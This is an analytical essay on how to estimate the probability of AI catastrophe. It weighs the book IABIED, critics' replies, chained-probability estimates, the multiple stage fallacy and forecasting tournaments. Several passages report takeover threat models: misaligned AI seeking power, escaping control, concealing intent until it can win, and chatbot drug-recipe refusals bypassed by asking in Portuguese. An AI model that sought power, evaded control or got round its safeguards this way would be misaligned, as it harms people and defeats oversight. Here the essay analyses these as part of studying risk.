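Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think this research would have to succeed on the first real attempt. Researchers can test a weak AI safely because it couldn't kill everyone if the test went wrong. A superintelligence could kill everyone, and results from tests on weaker AI might not apply to it, much as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

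Collier argues that this makes failure certain only if superintelligence is very different from earlier systems. If AI improves in small steps, researchers can apply what they learn from each generation to the next. She found only two sentences in the introduction about why progress should be sudden. Kraus hopes that AI systems will speed up alignment research before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

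Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book doesn't rely on sudden progress, and that Sable improves itself very little before it has taken over. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already know a lot about spaceflight, but a mistake would still kill everyone. He thinks today's alignment research is relevant but insufficient.

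Collier admitted that she had overstated the point about speed, but she maintained her main objection that the book has to show that present plans will fail, and its arguments show at most that they might. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

Her objection is good. The asteroid example shows why a failure would be final, but it is little help in estimating how likely failure is, since a well-tested spacecraft might have a 90% chance of succeeding on its only attempt. To be nearly certain of failure, we would need evidence that alignment is extremely difficult. One of Harms's defenders cited some from the book, which describes many safeguards that stopped working unexpectedly. For instance, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but users got around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied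 that many other safeguards have worked. This mixed record is a reason to expect serious failures, but not to be nearly certain that every future attempt will fail.

### From "current techniques" to "ever"

*IABIED Book Review* (2026) quotes the book's full claim, which is conditional on the builders using something like current techniques and understanding AI about as well as people do now. The book's title states the claim without these conditions. Shlegeris is sympathetic to the conditional version but objects that the book moves back and forth between it and the unconditional one.

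Shlegeris describes two ways to get from the limited claim to the book's title. One is to argue that someone will build superintelligence in a world much like today's. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't mean this, because they don't commit to a date. The other is to argue that the world may change a lot first, but that none of the changes will matter. By the time someone builds superintelligence, researchers might have worked for years with powerful AI, seen it misbehave and learned how to correct it. He says the book has almost nothing on why this wouldn't help.

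A commenter under his review defends the limited claim as plainly true and thinks readers can understand the book without the missing step. The commenter has never heard a realistic account of how things go well without an agreement to delay superintelligence for a long time. If there is none, the book's practical advice may be right even if its title is too strong.

But the overall probability depends heavily on how likely the conditions are. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 95% chance if superintelligence comes from something like current techniques and knowledge, and a 40% chance if both have improved substantially. If they give the first case a 60% chance, their overall probability is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.4, or 73%. Harms thinks there may be several fundamental changes in method before superintelligence. He mentions this possibility to show that today's safety training may become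 obsolete, but it also makes the limited claim less informative about what will happen.

The story of Sable also leaves out how the world might change. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI rules. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic even for 2025, and less plausible for a world with AI as capable as Sable. If he is right, safety testing and regulation will develop alongside AI, although they might still not be good enough.

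### Being right and being sure

Harms defends the book differently in his reply to a philosophy blogger who called its authors overconfident. He says the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. He concedes that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake, because no single book on a wild, controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident.

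The distinction is sound, since a detective may be right about who committed a murder and still lack the evidence to convince a jury. But the distinction also means that the book alone can't justify near-certainty, and anyone who wants to adopt its authors' confidence needs to know what other evidence they have seen.

Harms says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely that failure would be if the problem were solvable. Suppose a small group had an 80% chance of failing so far if researchers will solve alignment in time, and a 100% chance if nobody will. The Bayes factor from the group's failure is then only 1.25. Close study of why each idea failed could be much stronger evidence, but it is hard for outsiders to assess.

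Harms also accuses the blogger of overconfidence for putting the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. That is as far from 50% as 97.4% is, but someone with a prior of 5% needs far less evidence to reach 2.6% than to reach 97.4%.

Model uncertainty is a harder problem for the confident pessimist. Bensinger quotes a conversation in which Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure when other serious people had models that implied much less risk. Yudkowsky answered that being uncertain doesn't create a chance of success. He said that someone who has a theory that their rocket will explode, and who doesn't understand rockets very well, shouldn't expect it to land safely. He added that recruiting more optimists with more theories wouldn't make the first flying machine fly.

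Englander accepted that a rocket is less likely to work if its builders are confused about how to build it. But he argued that the comparison with rockets might be wrong, and that near-certainty requires being very sure the comparison holds. Yudkowsky replied that some people are optimistic about every hard problem, so anyone who gave weight to them could never notice that a situation was hopeless.

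That reply shows that the mere existence of optimists is weak evidence, because we would expect to find some whether or not the danger was real. The same is true of pessimists. But the reply doesn't show how often arguments like Yudkowsky's turn out to be wrong, which is what Englander wanted to know. Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends the book, agrees that its authors are overconfident. But he thinks its argument doesn't depend on their confidence, because a large chance of losing to a superintelligence is reason enough not to build one.

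### The case for near-zero risk

People who are nearly certain that AI won't cause a catastrophe also have serious arguments. Humanity has never gone extinct, past predictions of doom have failed, and people usually correct course when a technology proves dangerous.

The lack of a precedent can support a very low probability. Under the rule of succession, if something has failed to happen in *n* trials and we knew nothing else beforehand, its chance of happening in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which gives a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next one. But if we count only centuries with superhuman AI, *n* is zero and the chance is 50%. Neither number is a sensible forecast, and they differ so much because the result depends almost entirely on whether AI resembles earlier dangers. The record may also make the past look safer than it was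 because, as with the collider at Brookhaven, only survivors can check it.

Failed predictions are limited evidence in a similar way, because anyone alive to check a past prediction of human extinction was certain to find it wrong. Failed predictions of lesser disasters are more informative. Paul Ehrlich, in *The Population Bomb* (1968), predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famine on that scale never came. Such failures are good reasons to distrust a persuasive argument for doom, but they don't justify a probability near zero. By the rule of succession, a hundred failed predictions would put the chance that the next one is right at about 1%. Lowering that chance to 0.01% would take about 10,000 failed predictions, all comparable to the prediction about AI.

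Farmers averted much of the predicted famine by growing more productive crops, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Kraus expects AI to cause visible trouble, such as job losses and new kinds of fraud, before superintelligence arrives, and thinks public alarm could lead to stricter rules. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus rightly says that it would take a separate book to defend such a broad claim.

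The optimist's general claim needs just as much support. People have time to correct course when the early damage is visible and survivable, as it was with the ozone layer. In his reply to Collier, Harms notes that an AI too weak to take over might show no interest in doing so, because trying wouldn't help it. If that is right, the most important warning might never come. Deciding not to build superintelligence would also correct course, but it would not settle whether building it is safe.

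Some skeptics think superintelligence may never arrive. Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, compares people who take its arrival for granted to a scientist who assumes we will soon bring back dinosaurs. He is right to ask for evidence, but his argument supports a near-zero chance of catastrophe only if arrival is almost impossible. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives would have to put the chance of arrival at 0.1% to get an overall risk of 0.01%. That is hard to defend when, as Piper notes, AI models keep improving by every known measure and companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

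To justify a near-zero estimate, an optimist therefore needs a positive reason to be almost sure that at least one of the book's three premises is false, such as a well-tested method that keeps AI safe as it becomes more capable. Doubts about the pessimists' arguments aren't enough, because an unproven danger can still be real. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky's 99.5% estimate is premature, but also that it is far too early for skeptics to claim they have won the argument.

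### When near-certainty is earned

A forecaster is justified in being nearly certain when almost every way events could go leads to the same result, and good evidence from similar cases shows this. The forecast that a weaker player will lose at chess to the program Stockfish meets both conditions. Nearly all the moves the player might choose lose, and many finished games show this. The rules also stay the same, and the player can't win by doing something outside the game, such as turning off the computer.

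Near-certainty that a lottery ticket will lose is justified because nearly all of a known number of equally likely combinations lose. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that a good future is a small target, since almost no random arrangement of the solar system contains people. But developers train an AI on human writing and correct the problems they notice, so its goals aren't chosen at random. Nobody knows how much this improves the odds.

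There is less reason to be confident that a first rocket launch will fail, even though many parts have to work at once. SpaceX's first three rockets failed to reach orbit, but the Saturn V, which later carried astronauts to the Moon, flew successfully on its first launch in 1967, and the space shuttle reached orbit on its first launch in 1981 with two people on board. Bensinger accepts that NASA's successes show people can sometimes get many things right together, so he doesn't think the number of ways to fail is enough to prove that doom is likely.

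The Saturn V's engineers had tested its engines on the ground and learned from many earlier rockets that exploded. Alignment researchers have less theory to work with and are less sure that their tests will apply to the system that matters. They could reasonably expect a worse record than NASA's, and even a 50% chance of failure would be alarming when everyone's life is at stake. But a forecaster who puts the chance of failure at 99% needs to know much more about the particular AI system than that it is new, complicated and hard to test.

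## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Many forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe by listing the things that would all have to happen first, estimating the probability of each one and multiplying. This makes their reasoning easier to inspect, but the answer can depend heavily on how they divide up the argument. A long list of steps tends to make the outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or safety.

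### A 2.6% chance in five steps

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, to whom Harms replied, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. He named five safeguards that could stop a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) from killing or disempowering everyone. Catastrophe happens only if all five fail, and each probability assumes that the safeguards above it have already failed.

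| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods make the AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 30% |
| AI does something alarming before it can win, and people shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| Even a superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

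The chance of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks a reader is much more likely to die this way than in a car accident.

He also used the method to argue against near-certainty about catastrophe. Someone who gives each of the five safeguards a 90% chance of failing should put catastrophe at only 59%, or at 33% if each has an 80% chance. To reach 95%, a forecaster who thinks all five are equally likely to fail has to be about 99% sure that each one will.

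No single number in the table is extreme, but small changes to several of them can together change the result substantially. A reader who is 20 percentage points less hopeful about each of the three middle safeguards gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 10.8%, about four times the original figure.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky described what he came to call the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone lists several stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a misleadingly small answer. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver saw six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* compares this to winning six coin tosses in a row,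 which has a chance of 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

After Trump had survived four of the stages, Silver's method gave him only a 25% chance of surviving the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him 74%. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. Yudkowsky instead criticizes the method, in which he sees three common errors.

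The first error is to estimate later stages without considering what success in the earlier ones would reveal. Suppose Trump had a 20% chance of being a strong candidate, who survives each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, who survives each stage 40% of the time. His chance of surviving any one stage, judged in advance, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%, which matches Silver's figure. But his chance of surviving all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11%, about seven times what Silver's multiplication gives. A weak candidate would probably have lost early, so one who survives four stages is probably strong and, in this example, has a 72% chance of surviving the last two, close to the markets' 74%.

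The second error is to treat a stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

The third is that people avoid giving any stage a very high probability. For Trump to have a 74% chance of surviving two more stages, his chances had to be something like 90% and 80%. Yudkowsky noted that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without the markets. He thought people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake.

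Soares pointed out in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six.

Silver's method also gives incoherent results when applied to every candidate. Seventeen major candidates sought the nomination that year, and all of them faced difficulties. If each had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%, even though one of them was almost certain to win.

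### Harms's objections to the 2.6%

Harms thinks the 2.6% estimate contains all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had written that many steps look uncertain if we take "the outside view" on each, judging it from general experience rather than from its details. Harms replied with an example in which the same method gives an alarming answer. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting through it. If they gave every year the same chance, they would have to put the chance of surviving the century at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of ruin at about 63%.

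This calculation goes wrong in the same way as Silver's. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity each year. The risk is then 1% in the first year but only about 10% over the whole century. If humanity survived the first few decades, that would be strong evidence that the AI was harmless, so the risk in 2093 would be far below 1%.

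Harms's most specific complaint is that Bentham's Bulldog counts the same evidence twice in the two steps about making AI safe. The second step assumes that the usual training has already failed, but the reasons for hope that Bentham's Bulldog gives there include using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to direct the AI's drives and training it in many different environments. Harms would find it more natural to merge the two steps into one with a 91% chance of success, which would leave the overall estimate unchanged but make the optimism easier to see.

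Harms also objects that the 60% chance of a shutdown depends on too many things happening. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He cites the blogger's own arithmetic, which shows that if each of five things has an 80% chance, all of them happen only a third of the time. This is a fair reason to doubt the 60%, but Harms's argument also relies on a chain of steps. If people were frightened enough to unite against an AI, they would probably also be frightened enough to keep the technology banned, so the chance of all five is likely to be higher than a third.

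The last step has a similar problem. Bentham's Bulldog thought an AI might be unable to kill everyone because it would need experiments that it couldn't run in secret. But that step already assumes that no alarm has led people to shut the AI down, so Harms sees little reason for secrecy. The AI could have money, human helpers and access to laboratories.

The five steps don't cover every route to disaster. People could use an obedient AI to kill everyone, a single rogue AI could threaten humanity even if most AIs were safe, or people could gradually lose their power to AI systems that outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people deliberately use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at roughly 8%. If that risk hardly overlaps with the 2.6% from the five steps, his total for AI is about 10%. The 2.6% is therefore not comparable to an estimate that covers every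 kind of AI catastrophe.

These criticisms are good reasons to raise the 2.6% estimate, but not to replace it with near-certainty. Harms holds that anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5%, assuming someone builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's chain gives 2.9% for misaligned AI alone when its first step is removed.

### When multiplying is right

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because his probabilities are explicitly conditional. In that case, the multiplication is simply correct:

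*P*(A and B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B | A) × *P*(C | A and B).

He added that people often make the opposite mistake and don't multiply the probabilities at all, as the analysts in Istanbul did when they judged an invasion and a diplomatic break together more likely than a break alone. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because if Trump survived the first three stages he would very likely survive the rest, while a failure to make AI safe by ordinary training is far from guaranteeing death.

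Yudkowsky's harshest example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one plausible route to revival. For instance, he had thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a society able to do it would have very cheap computers. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

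Kaufman admitted that it is hard to imagine a surprising success and fully adjust to it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that everything up to and including long-term storage would go well. If it did, that might be because cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. To allow for such possibilities, Kaufman would have had to adjust dozens of estimates.

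Kaufman defended the general method by noting that businesses often predict sales by estimating what share of potential customers will get through each step of a purchase. He said this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can measure each step and correct its estimates, and nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe. He was right, though, that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails.

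A long chain of steps doesn't always produce a small probability. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), a blogger considers eleven claims, each of which would be a reason not to expect doom, and still reaches a 42% chance of doom before adjusting for other people's views. The estimate stays that high because the blogger finds several of the claims barely plausible. Eleven equal steps would each need a probability of about 92.5% to give the same result.

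The blogger's final estimate had been 3.38% a year earlier. Most of the fivefold increase came from a change in how the blogger adjusted the result of the eleven steps, which had itself risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Someone who saw only the two final estimates might have thought that the evidence of danger had grown five times stronger.

### Steps to safety

Soares thinks forecasters usually apply the method to the wrong outcome. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that catastrophe is the default and that many things have to go right to avoid it. He wrote that people kept asking how he could be so confident that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe, when he believes the narrow target is survival. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%.

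His list of what has to go right has three parts:

- **The world:** at least one leading organization needs to know a way of using AI to prevent others from destroying the world, and needs enough time to build that AI safely.
- **The research:** people working on alignment need to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, much of the time without an advanced AI to study.
- **The organization:** its managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff need to avoid leaking the technology.

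Soares anticipated the objection that this is the multiple stage fallacy in reverse. He conceded that the requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate chances. They are correlated because they depend on how competently humanity handles AI. He said that adding more requirements can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

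This limit is sensible, but it means the length of the list adds little to the case for doom. Most of Soares's confidence depends on a single judgment about human competence, which he supports largely with the poor response to COVID-19. Critics in the comments said he had left out the premise that an AI which escapes control early would go on to defeat humanity. If the chance of that is only 60%, early escapes can't justify a probability of ruin above 60%, however badly people do on everything else. Another commenter said he had ignored the possibility of a huge effort to avert disaster after an early warning.

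People can also inflate the risk by listing many separate routes to disaster. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each route is 1%, the total is just under 10%. A 5% chance sounds modest for almost any route, so a writer can raise the total by thinking of more routes. Often the writer gives no numbers and just calls the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. Readers then can't tell whether the routes are likely enough to matter.

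### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, is a much more careful example of the method. It covers catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He explained each of his six probabilities, warned readers about the multiple stage fallacy, and noted that some catastrophes could happen even if one of the premises were false.

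Others have since given their own numbers for the same premises, including Soares in his review and the forecaster Eli Lifland in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith reported the answers of a group of superforecasters from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
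|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 80% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 58% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
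| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 5% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **0.2%** | **5%** | **30%** | **69%** |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 300, but the table shows where the disagreement is. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and their lower total comes entirely from the last three. Carlsmith points out that the final premise is largely ethical, since it concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to take power from humanity permanently. Without that premise, the superforecasters' total is 0.5% and his is 5.4%, which narrows the gap between them from about 25 times to about ten.

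When the superforecasters directly estimated the chance that all six premises were true, they said 1%, five times the product of their median answers for the separate premises. They may have made the errors Yudkowsky describes, but multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each estimate two steps. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those is 18%.

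The same superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Multiplied together, these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The later deadline explains some of the difference from 0.2%, but anyone who quotes either figure as the superforecasters' view should also state the question they were asked.

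Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the format, because it lies between the 1.6% that six even-odds steps would give and the 12.5% that three would. He tested this on himself with a three-step version of the argument, giving the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With all six steps he got 69%, although his view of the danger hadn't changed and he knew the format could affect his answer. Carlsmith got 5% again with three steps, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so this is weak evidence that the format made no difference.

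Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many separate things to happen. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to show that someone is unlikely to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought forecasters should work out how many separate things a claim requires, and make any hidden common cause its own step. In Silver's case, that step would have been whether Trump was an effective campaigner. Carlsmith saw no strong reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds.

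But he accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage might often be able to disempower everyone, and he was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Even in the original report, his estimates ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. That range is a better guide to the method's precision than the 5% estimate.

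### Checking a chain of steps

A reader can rewrite such an estimate as a chain of steps to the opposite outcome. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these steps probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. But a person who accepted both this chain and Carlsmith's would put survival at 22.5% and catastrophe at 5%, when the two must add up to 100%.

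The person then has to work out which chain is wrong. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity were sure to survive when all three were met, and had a 40% chance when at least one was missing, its overall chance of survival would rise to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54%.

Lifland recommends a similar exercise, based on board games. A good player thinks about which positions would nearly guarantee a win. A forecaster can similarly ask how humanity might reach a state in which nobody will release an AI that takes over. Lifland thinks this makes it harder to forget how many developers there could be, all of whom have to be careful or under control. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that asking about winning in general would bring in too many other dangers, such as people misusing safe AI.

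It also helps to merge steps and estimate the result directly. Bentham's Bulldog's two alignment steps imply a 9% chance that people fail to make superintelligence safe by any method. A reader who would have put that chance at 20% should doubt at least one of the two 70% figures. Replacing 9% with 20% raises the final estimate from 2.6% to 5.8%.

The most useful question is often how the failure of one step would change the next step's chance of success. Suppose alignment has a two-thirds chance of being easy, in which case any serious approach has a 95% chance of working, and a one-third chance of being hard, in which case each has a 20% chance. The first approach then has a 70% chance of working. But if it fails, alignment is probably hard, and the second approach has only a 28% chance. Bentham's Bulldog meant his second 70% to allow for the first failure, but a reader who accepts these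 assumptions should use 28% instead, which raises the total to 6.2%.

Asking the same question can lower a pessimist's estimate. If a laboratory's researchers foresee every lethal problem in time, they are probably also good at telling real solutions from fake ones. Someone who gives the first achievement a 20% chance should therefore give the second a much higher chance, assuming the first.

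## How forecasts about AI have turned out

No one can yet check forecasts of what human-level AI will do to humanity, but many other forecasts about AI, most of them about technical progress, have already proved right or wrong. They show how wrong well-informed people can be about AI, and they are indirect evidence about whether people at either end of the debate understand it better than others do.

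### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

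The organizers offered money for persuading others, yet four months of debate changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence. They think participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more when they would not soon be shown wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

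That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts about the next three years and alarming ones about 2100.

After the tournament, one participant said they had never changed their mind in a written comment thread and wanted to talk to people instead. Another said they often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of their own reasoning. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between 3% and 0.38% may reflect who took part rather than what they knew.

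How a question is asked can matter even more for very small probabilities. In a related survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. But nobody had tested that, so the difference between one expert's 1% and another's 0.01% may partly come from how they express "very unlikely" as a number.

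### The first 38 results

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
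| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts gave the Olympiad result alone about 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns for all four results gives a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

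Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off, with a median forecast of $3.50 per kilogram when the actual figure was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants from both groups did worse than both a rule that extended current trends and a rule that predicted no change. The median of all the forecasts was far more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, but it wasn't clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

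The organizers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the test could have missed a modest relationship. It also had little chance of showing whether the participants most worried about AI were more accurate than the least worried. The two groups had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so their scores would be similar however much they disagreed about 2100.

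Underestimating AI progress can lead superforecasters to underestimate the danger too, because a low forecast can come from doubting that human-level AI will arrive. But suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 1.5% chance if it does. Becoming certain of its arrival would raise the total only to 1.5%. To get near 50%, the superforecaster would also have to change their mind about what such an AI would do. The four results in the table provide little evidence about that.

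The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people at the end of 2024, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

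| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
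| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents predicted AI's scores on most of the technical tests well, but were less accurate about how AI would affect the world. They expected less than half the revenue growth that occurred, and more public concern than there was. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which the respondents had given only a 30% chance of happening. Similarly, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

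People who expect extreme outcomes from AI can therefore be good at forecasting its near future. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the accurate forecasts of test scores would "naively" suggest human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The caveat is warranted because two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about how much the tests resemble real work, and so expect human-level AI decades apart.

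AI's effects are even harder to forecast than its test scores. Respondents could extend a trend for each test, but they had poorer data on AI's effects and no examples of what they feared most. If forecasts of revenue are less accurate than forecasts of test scores, forecasts of extinction are probably less accurate still, and we can't tell from the survey whether they are too high or too low.

### Grading whole scenarios

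In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

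The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Its forecast of OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion instead of about $20 billion. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group now thinks the lead was two months at most.

The 65% figure depends on choices the group made after seeing the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. One of the original graphs also contained an error. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's own model. To its credit, the group published specific numbers that others could check, which few people with dramatic views of AI have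 done.

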